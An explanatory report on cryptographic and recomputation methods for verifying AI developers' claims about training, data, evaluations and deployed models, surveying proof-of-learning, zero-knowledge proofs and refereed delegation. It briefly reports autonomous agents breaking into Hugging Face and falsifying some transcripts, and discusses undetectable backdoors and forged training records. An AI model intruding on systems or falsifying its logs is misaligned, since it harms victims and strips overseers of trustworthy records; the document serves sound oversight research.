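# Using Computational Hardness for AI Oversight: Proofs of Training, Inference and Evaluation

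## What an overseer needs to check, and how hard problems help

Developers of AI systems make claims about how much computing power went into a model, what data it was trained on, how it scored on safety tests, and whether the model now serving customers is the one that was tested. One family of methods for verifying such claims relies on computational hardness, the fact that some computations are easy to check but, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to fake. For example, a computer can multiply two 300-digit prime numbers in far less than a second, but nobody has published a practical way to recover the primes from their product. So a person who can produce the primes almost certainly knew them from the start, and anyone who has the product can check them with a single multiplication.

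An overseer can use the same gap to test a developer's claims without trusting the developer or seeing its secrets. Recomputation means running part of a claimed computation again and comparing the results. A zero-knowledge proof shows that somebody carried out a computation correctly and reveals nothing else about the private inputs. In attestation, a chip signs a statement about which software it is running, often inside a secure enclave, a region of memory that the machine's operator is not meant to read or alter. The party making the claim is called the prover, and the party checking it is called the verifier. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) borrows these terms from computer security and applies them to cases where the prover may be a company or a state and the verifier may be a government body or a third party.

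### Why outsiders take claims on trust

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for independent audits of the leading developers, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write that most outside assessments of AI systems rely on public information and public products. This material rarely shows the exact conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. Baker and colleagues list other gaps that remain when an overseer tests the public product directly. The overseer can't examine systems that a company runs only in-house. A dishonest developer might recognize the tester from the prompts or the network address and serve a better-behaved system. A model's behavior also doesn't reveal its training history.

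Some outside evaluators do get deeper access, but largely on the developer's terms. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has worked under several such arrangements. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the risk report. Anthropic could veto their review or redact any of it, but redacted nothing. The next month, METR had much more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It could state its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could speed up other developers. Readers can't weigh that evidence themselves, so they have to trust METR's judgment of it, which is probably better than having to trust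 Anthropic's.

The Hugging Face case shows how narrow the terms of an outside inquiry can be. In July 2026, autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only outside inquiry, in which three researchers worked for six days in OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could strike any non-public information from their report. But OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and they called the inquiry an excellent precedent.

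Developers have reasons to withhold information. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety-relevant information could help malicious actors and some, such as compute or training details, is commercially sensitive. A model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training, are the most valuable information to protect, because anyone who copies them has the model. Even ordinary query access leaks some information. Goyal and colleagues cite work in which outsiders used such access to extract training data and to train imitations of a model. Disclosure is a greater concern between rival states.

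Evaluators also have reasons to keep their test questions secret from the developer. The developer could train on the questions, and some, such as those about weapons, may be classified.

Limited access to a model hampers an auditor most when the developer may be lying. Goyal and colleagues simulated three kinds of audit and varied how much of the model's internals the auditor could see. For estimating whether a classifier treated two groups differently, extra queries and computing helped more than extra access. In another task, the developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input, and the auditor had to spot the substitution. Success at this task depended on access, and seeing the model's early internal layers helped most. The target models were small classifiers that the researchers had trained themselves, 1,500 of them for this task, so the result is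 only suggestive for frontier systems. A cryptographic proof can rule out this kind of substitution without revealing the model's internals.

Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels of assurance. The first level matches the best current practice, and an auditor at the highest level could rule out material deception by the company. They judge the top two levels not yet feasible, technically or organizationally. Most methods based on hard problems aim for these two levels, where the verifier has to account for possible lies as well as mistakes.

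### Five questions and a scale of maturity

What an overseer might want to know about an AI system comes down to five questions.

1. Did the declared run produce these weights? The developer presents a model and a training transcript, meaning the record of the run: code, data order, random seeds and saved checkpoints of the weights. The verifier wants to know that the model really came out of that run.
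2. Did the run obey the rules on compute and data? A developer may declare a run honestly and still have exceeded a limit on total computation, or have included forbidden data such as certain biological sequences.
3. Was this model tested as reported? That means the right model, the full set of questions and the true score.
4. Is the deployed model the tested one? Customers who reach a model over the internet cannot see which one is answering, and as Balan, Learney and Wood (2025), in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, point out, they may be getting a version that is cheaper to run than the one they paid for.
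5. Is there undeclared computing? Perfect answers to the first four questions leave open whether the developer also carried out a second run that it never mentioned.

The list follows the sub-goals that Baker and colleagues set for verifying an international agreement, with some regrouping. The sub-goals are to check whether declared uses of computing are described accurately (questions 1 and 4), whether those uses have the required properties (questions 2 and 3), and whether anything is missing from the declarations (question 5). A prover can hide work inside a known data center or hide the data center itself, and the two cases call for different tools. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all traffic in and out of a computing cluster. This addresses unreported work in known clusters, but the paper places hidden clusters outside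 its scope.

A prover who wants to cheat will do so on whichever question the verifier checks worst. If a regime would catch a violation of any of the first four kinds 99% of the time but an undeclared run only 10% of the time, a sensible cheat will choose the undeclared run and be caught 10% of the time. Baker and colleagues draw this conclusion about their own sub-goals, which is partly why they propose six separate layers of verification, from features inside chips to whistleblower programs.

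Proposals for answering the five questions are at very different stages of development, which can be divided into four: design on paper, laboratory prototype, pilot with real parties, and production use. A full chain of proofs from raw data to final answer was a design on paper when Balan and colleagues described it in 2025; they knew of no implementation. FlashProve, Anthropic's open-source system for proving which model produced an answer, is a laboratory prototype. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times. Overhead is the extra work a method adds compared with running the same computation without it; here it falls on the provider, who has to produce the proof. The UK AI Security Institute has used enclaves to run confidential safety evaluations in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a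 nonprofit that builds privacy software. Digital signatures, which let a browser confirm that a website is genuine, have been in production use for decades.

How ready a method is also depends on the adversary it must resist. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) grades methods as near-term or as needing research and development, and it gives both grades to a separate guarantee processor, sealed in a tamper-proof case beside the AI chip, that keeps verifiable records of training. Building the processor on existing commercial enclaves is near-term work, but making it withstand a determined adversary needs research.

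### Who might cheat

The company is the most obvious party to distrust. It competes on capability and speed while also judging whether its own systems are too risky to release, which Brundage and colleagues call a structural conflict of interest. It also owns the machines and keeps the logs, so a verifier who distrusts the company cannot rely on those logs.

Sometimes the developer is the victim and wants the proof for its own protection. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains that a user cannot confirm that a reply came from the model the developer names, because a routing service might have substituted another model to save money or an attacker might have tampered with the text on its way. An employee with the right permissions could do the same from inside the company. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a meeting of more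 than 100 researchers on verifying AI development, gives protection against insiders as a reason for developers to adopt such proofs voluntarily.

A state is harder to oversee because it can take chips apart, corrupt a supplier or silence a witness. The workshop's organizers doubt that statements from trusted hardware would be enough on their own in a data center that a hostile state controls. They expect outside measurements, such as power draw, to resist some kinds of manipulation better but give much less precise information.

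AI agents may now falsify records too. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which covers the Hugging Face break-in, reports that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts examined, though every observed case was small in scale. A log is therefore good evidence only if the system it describes could not edit it.

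The choice of method depends partly on which of these parties the verifier distrusts. A zero-knowledge proof gives the same assurance whoever produced it, provided they cannot break its cryptography. An enclave's statement is only as trustworthy as the chip's maker, the handling of its keys and the physical security of the server.

### When hardness works against the overseer

In AI safety, cryptographic hardness has so far been better known as an obstacle to oversight. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a dishonest trainer can give a client a classifier with a backdoor that no feasible test will detect. The backdoor lets someone change the classifier's output by slightly changing the input. For some training methods, it stays undetectable even if the client has the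 weights and the training data. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved a related limit on filters placed outside a model: for some models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell harmful prompts from innocent ones. Both results concern what can exist, and Ball and colleagues grant that their models may behave in contrived ways. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, has since narrowed the concern about backdoors. If a backdoor enters a model only through the labels on poisoned training data, a defender with the weights and as many labeled examples as the attacker used can reconstruct the trigger condition. Verification instead uses hard problems to keep a developer from lying successfully to the overseer. Goldwasser and colleagues name verified training as a partial remedy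 for backdoors. They add that the verifier would also have to control or check the random numbers, that proving takes the trainer considerably more work than honest training, and that the remedy does not extend easily to a client who relies on the trainer for expertise as well as computing power.

### The cryptographic tools

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a standard one, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Its output begins 2cf24dba for "hello" and 185f8db3 for "Hello". Terabytes of model weights also shrink to 64 characters, and changing the last digit of one weight gives an unrelated string. Two different files with the same hash must exist, since there are more possible files than hashes. Nobody has published such a pair for SHA-256, and most of what follows relies on the difficulty of finding one.

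A commitment is a short published value that fixes hidden data, so that its owner can reveal the data later but not change it. Suppose a developer wants to put a test score, 71 out of 100, on record today and disclose it next month. Publishing the hash of "71" would reveal the score, because anyone can hash all 101 possible scores and see which one matches. So the developer hashes the score together with a long random number and publishes the result. Next month it reveals both the score and the random number, and anyone can repeat the hash to check them. Balan and colleagues name the two properties a commitment needs. It must be hiding, meaning that it reveals nothing about the data, and binding, meaning that its owner cannot open it to a different value. To change the 71 to a 91, the developer would need to find a second input with the same hash.

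A developer can commit to its weights before the test, so that swapping in a better-behaved model afterwards would create a detectable mismatch. The evaluator can also commit to its questions before seeing the model, so that it cannot later be accused of picking them to make the model look bad.

A training run may leave millions of records, but a verifier will want to look at only a few. A Merkle root is a single hash that commits the prover to the whole set and lets them prove that any one item belongs to it by sending little extra data. With eight checkpoints, the prover hashes each one, then hashes the results in pairs, leaving four hashes, then two, then one. The last hash is the root, which the prover publishes. When the verifier asks for checkpoint 3, the prover sends it with three other hashes: those of checkpoint 4, the pair 1–2, and the group 5–8. The verifier hashes checkpoint 3,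 combines the result with each of the three hashes in turn, hashing each time, and compares the final hash with the published root. A false checkpoint would give a different root. Each doubling of the set adds only one hash to the proof, so for a set of 1,048,576 items the prover sends 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, along with the requested item.

A digital signature shows who made a commitment, which the commitment alone does not. The signer keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key. Only someone with the private key can produce a valid signature, but anyone with the public key can check it. A toy version of the RSA signature scheme has the public key (33, 3) and the private key 7. To sign the message 2, the signer computes 2⁷ = 128 and takes the remainder on division by 33, which is 29. The verifier computes 29³ = 24,389 and takes the remainder on division by 33, which is 2, the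 original message. Anyone who can factor 33 into 3 × 11 can work out the private key, so real keys use numbers hundreds of digits long. A developer that signs the Merkle root of its training transcript cannot later disown it, and a chip that carries a signing key can sign a report of the software it is running, though in both cases what is signed may still be false.

Zero-knowledge proofs show that a claim is true, as in a well-known example with two balls. Paula tells Victor, who is color-blind, that one ball is red and the other green, though they look identical to him. Victor puts them behind his back, where he may swap them, then shows them again and asks whether he did. Paula can always tell if the colors differ, but if they are the same she can only guess, and her chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is 1 in 1,048,576. After 20 correct answers, Victor is convinced that the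 colors differ, but he has not learned which ball is red and could not convince anyone else.

Balan and colleagues list three requirements, all of which the game meets. An honest prover can convince the verifier of a true statement (completeness). A false statement passes only with a stated, very small probability (soundness). The verifier learns nothing beyond the truth of the statement (zero knowledge). For an AI system, the statement might be that the prover knows a set of weights that matches a public commitment and produces a particular answer to a particular prompt. The verifier can then be confident that the answer came from those weights without seeing them.

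Practical proof systems differ from the game in ways that affect how far to trust them. Paula could not beat the odds with any amount of computing power, but many working systems are sound only against a prover with limited computing power, who cannot, for example, find two inputs with the same hash. Cryptographers call these systems arguments. Most also replace the back-and-forth with a single published proof, for which the prover derives the verifier's random choices from a hash. Anyone can check the proof at any time, which suits a regulator or a public register. But a cheating prover can retry in private until an attempt works, so odds of one in a million are no longer low enough, and designers aim for about one in 2¹⁰⁰. All these figures assume that the underlying problems stay hard, and AI systems have recently begun to make that assumption less certain.

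### What random checks catch

Recomputation gets its soundness from chance. A verifier that repeated an entire training run would need as much computing power as the developer, so it repeats a random sample. Suppose that a fraction *f* of the items is false and the verifier checks *k* of them at random. Each check misses with probability 1 − *f*, all of them miss with probability (1 − *f*)ᵏ, and so the chance of catching at least one false item is

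1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ.

If 1% of the items are false, 100 checks have about a 63% chance of catching the cheat, and 500 checks have about a 99.3% chance. These chances don't depend on the total number of items, so 500 checks work as well on a billion items as on a million. As a rule of thumb, a 95% chance of detection takes about 3/*f* checks, where *f* is the fraction of items that are false.

That rule also shows that sampling fails when false steps are rare. If one step in a run of a million is false, 500 checks have a 0.05% chance of finding it, and 3/*f* comes to three million checks, which is more work than repeating the whole run. Sampling therefore catches bulk cheating, such as training on largely different data or serving a tenth of all requests with a cheaper model, but misses rare changes. Some rare changes matter a great deal. In one of the constructions of Goldwasser and colleagues,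 for example, the trainer follows the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. A verifier should check such critical points every time and sample the rest.

The formula holds only if the prover cannot predict the sample and every check of a false item detects it. To meet the first condition, the prover has to publish a Merkle root of all the items before the verifier draws the sample. If a check detects a false item only half the time, the effective *f* is halved, and 500 checks with *f* = 1% catch the cheat about 92% of the time instead of 99.3%.

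### Why honest re-runs can differ

The second condition is hard to meet because two honest runs of the same computation can disagree. Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of significant digits, and round after every operation. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, it gets 100.4, which rounds to 100, then adds the second 0.4 and rounds to 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which rounds to 101. Honest runs on working machines can therefore differ just because they add the same numbers in a different order.

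Real chips keep more digits in their running sums, but they add far more numbers. A graphics processor splits a long sum among thousands of arithmetic units, and the grouping can change with the chip model, the software version and the number of requests being handled together. *AViD Workshop 2026* lists the order of addition as one reason model outputs are not exactly reproducible. These differences start out tiny but can grow. A language model writes by scoring every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and picking one of the highest-scoring. When two candidates nearly tie, a difference in the last digit can change which one the model picks, and all the text after that point may differ.

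This means a verifier can't simply compare hashes, because a discrepancy in the last digit changes the hash just as a different model would. The verifier can require an identical order of operations, which constrains the prover's hardware and may slow it down, or it can accept results that are close enough, but any threshold for closeness will produce false alarms. If honest items fail the comparison one time in a thousand, 500 checks of an honest prover have about a 39% chance of producing at least one failure. A single failure is therefore not proof of cheating, and the verifier has to count failures. An honest prover will average half a failure in 500 checks. A prover who falsifies 1% of the items will average more than five, which is enough to stand out, but one who falsifies 0.1% will average only one, which the verifier can't distinguish from chance.

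## Checking a training run by repeating parts of it

Even a verifier with enough compute to repeat a whole training run couldn't check it by comparing the final weights, because rounding differences build up. In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) trained a small image classifier twice, with the same starting weights and the same data in the same order. The two sets of final weights were about 96% as far apart as those of two models trained independently with different starting weights.

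Repeating a single training step from the same saved weights almost eliminated the gap, leaving a difference of only about 0.1% of the distance between independent models. In each step, the computer runs a small batch of examples through the model, calculates how to change each weight to reduce the model's error, and adjusts the weights slightly. *SciCheck* (2026), a framework for verifying training, starts from the same observation that a whole run has no single correct result, but anyone with the committed starting point and data can reproduce a few steps, apart from rounding differences.

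### Proof-of-learning

Jia and colleagues turned this into a protocol.

1. The prover trains as usual and saves a checkpoint every *k* steps. It also records the settings, which examples went into each step, and a hash of those examples, so that it cannot make up the data later.
2. The prover encrypts this record so that only the verifier can read it, then signs and publishes it.
3. The verifier checks the starting weights. They must either pass a statistical test for randomness or come with a proof-of-learning of their own. Otherwise a prover could start from somebody else's finished model.
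4. For each epoch (one full pass through the data), the verifier measures how far the weights moved between neighboring checkpoints and picks the *Q* segments with the largest movements.
5. The verifier loads the checkpoint at the start of each chosen segment, repeats the *k* steps, and measures the distance between its result and the prover's next checkpoint. It accepts the run if every distance is at most a threshold, δ.

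The verifier picks the segments where the weights changed most, because honest training usually changes them gradually and a forged record is more likely to contain big jumps. *Arbitrating the integrity of stochastic gradient descent with proof-of-learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) reports that checking one or two segments per epoch was enough to expose the forgeries tried. But the odds of catching a forgery by random sampling don't apply, since a prover can predict which segments the verifier will pick.

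The prover has to store the checkpoints. A run of *E* epochs with *S* steps each leaves *ES*/*k* of them, each as large as the model. The verifier repeats *EQk* of the *ES* steps, a fraction *Qk*/*S* of the run. The image classifier took 200 epochs of 390 steps. If the prover saves a checkpoint every 39 steps, it must keep 2,000, and a verifier who checks one segment per epoch repeats a tenth of the run. Saving only once per epoch would cut storage to 200 checkpoints, but each segment would then be a whole epoch, so checking one per epoch would mean repeating the entire run. Storage matters more for large models. At two bytes per weight, 2,000 checkpoints of a trillion-parameter model would fill four petabytes.

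### Why the tolerance is the weak point

The threshold δ has to be larger than any difference that hardware noise causes when an honest prover's training is repeated, and smaller than the distance between unrelated models. Jia and colleagues set it about a hundred times smaller than that distance. Any result within δ passes, however the prover produced it, so a dishonest prover can exploit the tolerance that honest provers need. Longer segments save storage, but they accumulate more noise and so need a larger δ.

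Commitments don't close this gap, since the record may have been false from the start. Jia and colleagues argued that working backwards from a finished model to a plausible record would take at least as much computation as training. Their argument covers only the strategies they analyzed and is much weaker than the security argument for a standard hash function. Other researchers have since forged transcripts that pass such checks with less computation than honest training. *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* (Chang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) described this weakness as still unfixed.

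In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) measure the noise more carefully, because a single distance can hide a change concentrated in a few weights. Their verifier compares gradients, the calculated changes before the training program applies them to the weights, and looks at the whole spread of differences instead of one total. They set the boundary for acceptable differences by repeating honest training on ten kinds of GPU (graphics processor). The verifier picks segments at random after the prover has committed to the record. No form of cheating they tested succeeded, even when the cheater knew the boundary and stayed inside it. With settings fixed, the check wrongly rejected honest work less than 0.5% of the time. On Qwen3, an open-weight language model, the scheme added 14.3% to the total computation, not counting the one-time work of setting the boundary. It covers only cheating that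 shows up in the gradients, and it relies on a committee of checkers with an honest majority. The boundary is also empirical, so a cleverer attack could get past it.

### Tying the run to its data

Jia and colleagues mainly wanted to establish who had trained a model, but a regulator may care more about what data the developer trained it on. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, call a protocol for checking this a proof-of-training-data. It has to resist cheaters who will spend more than those proof-of-learning is designed to stop. Someone passing off a stolen model as their own gains little if the forgery costs more than training, but a developer hiding forbidden data might be willing to spend that much.

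Their first defense takes away the prover's freedom to choose the starting weights and the order of the data. Both come from a random seed, a number that determines all the later "random" choices, and the prover has to calculate the seed from the data itself:

seed = H(H(*d*₁) ∘ H(*d*₂) ∘ … ∘ H(*d*ₐ) ∘ *r*)

H is a hash function, *d*₁ to *d*ₐ are the training examples, ∘ joins strings end to end, and *r* is a random number that the prover picks so that it can run several experiments on the same data. Changing one letter in one example changes the seed, which changes the starting weights and the entire order of the examples. A prover that wants to declare a false dataset therefore needs one whose prescribed order happens to fit the real checkpoints, and no known method of finding one works better than guessing. The prover also can't design examples to push the weights in a chosen direction,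 because it has to fix the examples before it knows what the weights will be when each one is used.

The second defense tests whether the model really trained on the declared examples. Loss is a number that measures how badly a model predicts a text. Choi and colleagues define a memorization score for an example *d* at a checkpoint *W*:

M(*d*, *W*) = average loss on held-out examples − loss on *d*

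If the average loss on texts kept out of training is 3.10 and the loss on an example is 3.02, that example scores 0.08. The researchers found that, on average, the score jumps at the first checkpoint after the model trains on an example and then slowly fades, a pattern that made-up checkpoints don't show. The verifier can therefore sample 1% of the examples declared for each segment and check whether their scores peak at the right checkpoint.

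The same scores put an upper limit on how much declared data the prover skipped. A tenth of held-out examples have score changes below a certain threshold. Skipped examples should behave like held-out data, so about a tenth of them should fall below it too, while examples the model trained on rarely should. If 2% of a segment's declared examples fall below the threshold, the prover can have skipped at most about a fifth of the segment.

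Choi and colleagues tried this on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters (weights), which they trained on 8.8 billion tokens and saved every 1,000 steps. The test distinguished honest training from cases where they left out 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment's data. The memorization effect was clearer in larger models, up to the one billion parameters they tested, but weaker near the end of training. The verifier needs about 1.3% of the computing used for training, plus whatever it uses to repeat suspicious segments.

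Undeclared extra data is harder to find, because the verifier can't test examples it doesn't know about. In the experiments, the researchers secretly enlarged one segment, either by 50% with similar web text or by 5% with computer code. The memorization scores were normal, but the weights moved suspiciously far in that segment, and repeating it with only the declared data produced visibly different weights. A modest addition to a few segments would go undetected by both checks, so the method can't rule out a backdoor or a handful of copyrighted books. It also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, a standard stage in making current frontier models, because the model generates much of the data during training.

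### Spotting a forgery without the data

Chang and colleagues wanted to know which forgeries a check could rule out in general, rather than responding to attacks one at a time. Their analysis depends on two assumptions about what a forger can't do.

- The forger has no cheaper way than honest training to get from an honest start to the target model, unless its procedure makes use of the finished model. If a cheaper way existed, honest developers would use it too.
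- Finding data that makes a training step produce a chosen change costs more than running the step, just as solving a problem usually costs more than checking the answer.

Under these assumptions, they prove that when a forger tampers with the training procedure to save work, the checkpoints carry less information about the training data than honest checkpoints do. If the forger fakes the data instead, the data the verifier recovers from the checkpoints won't resemble real data. The verifier can check for both kinds of forgery with one test. It creates artificial images and adjusts them until training on them reproduces the prover's sequence of checkpoints, then trains new models on those images and tests the models on real ones. The better the new models do, the more likely the record is honest.

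The researchers compared honest records with seven forgeries each, for three kinds of image classifier and two standard image datasets. With the largest sets of artificial images they tried (500 or 1,000, depending on the dataset), the honest record was always more accurate than the best forgery, by a factor of 1.07 to 1.41. Smaller sets could reverse the result. In one case with 100 artificial images, the honest record was only 0.54 times as accurate as the best forgery.

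The scheme picks the best of several competing records, which suits a court deciding who owns a model. A regulator usually has one record from one developer and nothing to compare it with. Chang and colleagues haven't applied the scheme to large language models, for which the reconstruction step would take much more computation. They also don't discuss the defenses of Choi and colleagues, who say that theirs stop every scalable attack published by 2023. It is therefore unclear how weak repeated-segment checks remain when a verifier combines all the known defenses.

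### Settling a dispute with a referee

Refereed delegation replaces the tolerance with a second party who runs the same job. If the two final results agree, the client accepts that result. If they differ, a referee with little computing power finds out who is wrong. The client gets the right answer if at least one party is honest. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum proposed the method in 2013 for ordinary computer programs.

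Suppose companies A and B each train a model for a million steps from the same starting weights, and their final hashes differ. The referee asks both for the hash of their weights after step 500,000. If the hashes match, the referee searches the second half of the run for the disagreement. If they differ, the referee searches the first half. For example, if B first departed from the agreed procedure at step 700,001, the hashes match at step 500,000, differ at 750,000, match at 625,000 and 687,500, and differ at 718,750. Each question halves the range, and since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, about 20 rounds narrow it to a single step. The companies agree on the weights before that step but not after it, so the referee repeats that step alone and sees which company is wrong. The referee has received about 40 hashes, or 1,280 bytes, and repeated a millionth of the run.

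B can't avoid detection by sending false hashes during the search. Every round leaves a range of steps in which the two companies agree at the start and disagree at the end, so the search always finishes at a step that B can't justify.

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) addresses two remaining practical problems. The first is that nobody can keep a million checkpoints, and even hashing the full training state of an eight-billion-parameter model took about 15 seconds in the paper's tests. Trainers therefore save only *N* checkpoints in the original run. In a dispute, they repeat the disputed segment, save *N* more checkpoints within it, and continue until they reach a single step. The extra work is 1/*N* + 1/*N*² + 1/*N*³ + … of the run. With *N* = 20, this is under 6%, and the saved weights of the eight-billion-parameter model take up a few hundred gigabytes. With *N* = 100,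 the extra work falls to about 1%, but storage grows to a few terabytes. Finding the disputed step in a million-step run then takes three rounds instead of 20, since 100³ is a million.

A single training step of a large model may also be too much for the referee to compute. Verde therefore continues the search inside the step, down to one operation such as a matrix multiplication. If the parties disagree about which operation comes next or what its inputs are, the referee can settle the dispute from the hashes and the agreed program. It has to run the operation itself only if they agree on the inputs but disagree on the output. This takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

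### Making two honest runs match

The search works only if honest parties get identical hashes, which rounding differences normally prevent. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) has the trainer calculate with extra digits and round after each layer of the model. This removes most differences, because they are in the digits that rounding discards. But if one machine gets 2.4999 and another gets 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 3. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded in such close cases, and the auditor rounds the same way.

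With these logs, training runs on three different types of GPU ended with exactly the same weights. The tests used an image classifier with 23 million parameters and a GPT-2 model with 117 million. Training took the trainer 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and the auditor 1.3 to 1.7 times. For GPT-2, the log took up about 18 to 20 megabytes per step, which would be about 20 terabytes over a million steps, even though the auditor needed only about 20 of the logged choices in each step. A dishonest trainer could choose the rounding directions that suit it. But every model it could produce this way comes from the agreed data and settings, so it has little ability to insert anything specific.

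Arun and colleagues instead force every machine to add numbers in the same order, which slows training. Training a Llama language model with one billion parameters took 67% longer on an A100, a data-center GPU, but 374% longer on a T4, which has less memory. Fine-tuning a model with eight billion parameters took 126% longer. Because two companies each have to do the training, the total computing time for the one-billion-parameter model on the A100 is about 3.3 times that of one ordinary run. These figures are for a single GPU working in 32-bit arithmetic, while developers usually train large models on many GPUs at lower precision.

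*TAO* (2025) keeps the search for the disputed operation but allows for rounding differences. The referee compares the disputed result with a mathematical limit on rounding error. Where that limit is too loose to be useful, a committee votes on whether the error is larger than an honest prover's hardware normally produces. Provers can then use their hardware at full speed, but the check must again tolerate some error, although only for one operation at a time.

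The most complete demonstration so far, *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026), removed the single-GPU limit. The researchers trained a 1.61-billion-parameter language model on a cluster so that anyone can repeat any training step on one ordinary computer and get exactly the same bits. To do this, they fixed the order in which the machines combine their results and made the order of the data independent of the number of GPUs. They work at Gensyn, which has a commercial interest in such checks because it wants to build a training network from many computers whose owners don't trust each other.

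With exact matching, one wrong bit exposes a false step, and honest steps raise no false alarms. But it can't expose false steps that nobody checks, and Donaghy and colleagues note that a few poisoned examples can be enough to plant a backdoor. They propose publishing the data, code and checkpoints so that many volunteers can divide up the steps and check every one. Together the volunteers do at least as much computation as the original run, which is feasible for a small open model but would be hugely expensive for a frontier one.

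### What the verifier gets to see

All these checks reveal something valuable to the verifier. In proof-of-learning, the prover can keep its data private until the verifier asks for particular examples, but each epoch's requests can reveal more of the dataset. The expected share that the verifier sees is 1 − (1 − *Qk*/*S*)ᴱ. For the 200-epoch run above, with a tenth of each epoch checked, the chance that any given example stays hidden is less than one in a billion. Large language models are usually trained on most of their data only once, so the same rate of checking would reveal about a tenth of it, but the verifier would still receive the weights. In Chang and colleagues' scheme, the prover doesn't have to hand over data, but the verifier needs the checkpoints, including the final model.

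A company might accept this from an auditor it trusts, under contract and with good security. Between rival states, it would amount to handing over the model. Choi and colleagues suggest running the checks on an isolated cluster that both sides trust, so that the verifier otherwise receives only hashes. Building such a cluster may be as hard as the original problem. The alternative is a zero-knowledge proof, which keeps the transcript secret but requires much more computation.

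If the verifier has this access, repeating parts of a run gives a good answer to question 1, whether the declared run produced these weights. It only partly answers question 2, on compute and data rules. A verified transcript lets the verifier search the declared data for forbidden material and calculate how much computing the run used. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, so the GPT-2 run of Choi and colleagues took about 6 × 124 million × 8.8 billion, or 6.5 × 10¹⁸ operations. This total excludes computing that the transcript doesn't cover, such as abandoned runs or the use of another model to write some of the training data. Small additions to the data can also go undetected unless the verifier checks every step exactly.

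Most of these methods are laboratory prototypes. *OPEN-1B* comes closest to a pilot because outsiders can audit a real training run with public tools, but its developer had no secrets to protect. Governments would learn more from a pilot in which the developer keeps its weights private and does not choose the verifier.

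## Checking a model's outputs by recomputing them

A developer could prove that a training run produced certain weights and then use different ones to serve customers. A verifier can check whether the deployed model is the tested one (question 4) by running an answer from the service through the tested weights and seeing whether they would have produced the same text. A hash that the evaluator kept from the test confirms that the verifier is using the right weights.

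A mismatch can result from quantization or a software bug rather than fraud. Many providers save money by quantizing a model, which means storing its weights with fewer digits. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug at Anthropic that kept its service from picking the most likely tokens. The bug went unnoticed for weeks, although some people who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters back.

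### Why checking is cheaper than generating

A language model generates one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. For every new token, the chip has to read the weights from memory again, and it spends much of its time waiting for them. The verifier already has the finished text, so it can feed in the prompt and the answer together and get the model's predictions for every position in a single pass. This typically processes three to five times as many tokens per second as generation.

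Rounding differences could also make an answer regenerated from scratch differ from the original. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which 1,000 runs of the same prompt gave 80 different answers, even with random choice switched off. In a single pass, the verifier predicts each token from the provider's actual preceding text, so a rounding difference that flips one token doesn't invalidate the comparison of later tokens.

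However, the predictions are probabilities, and a service normally picks each token at random in proportion to them, so many answers would be legitimate. A seed determines these random picks, so a verifier who knows the seed can repeat them.

### One token worked by hand

Suppose the text so far is "She left the key under the", and the model has assigned probabilities to four possible next words. A common way to pick one is to take the logarithm of each word's probability, add to each a random number derived from the seed, and choose the word with the highest total. The random numbers follow the Gumbel distribution, so a word with a probability of 30% is chosen 30% of the time.

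| Word | Probability | Logarithm | Number from the seed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 0.50 | −0.69 | 0.10 | −0.59 |
| pot | 0.30 | −1.20 | 1.40 | 0.20 |
| stone | 0.15 | −1.90 | 0.75 | −1.15 |
| car | 0.05 | −3.00 | −0.30 | −3.30 |

An honest provider returns "pot". Without the seed, a verifier couldn't object to any of the four words, since even "car" should turn up one time in 20. The seed lets the verifier reject even the most probable word, "mat", because its total is 0.79 below that of "pot". Rounding on a different chip might change the probability of "mat" from 0.500 to 0.501, but that would move its total by only 0.002. Honest machines will disagree only when two totals nearly tie. If the seed had given "mat" 0.89 instead of 0.10, "mat" and "pot" would both have totaled 0.20, and an honest provider could have returned either.

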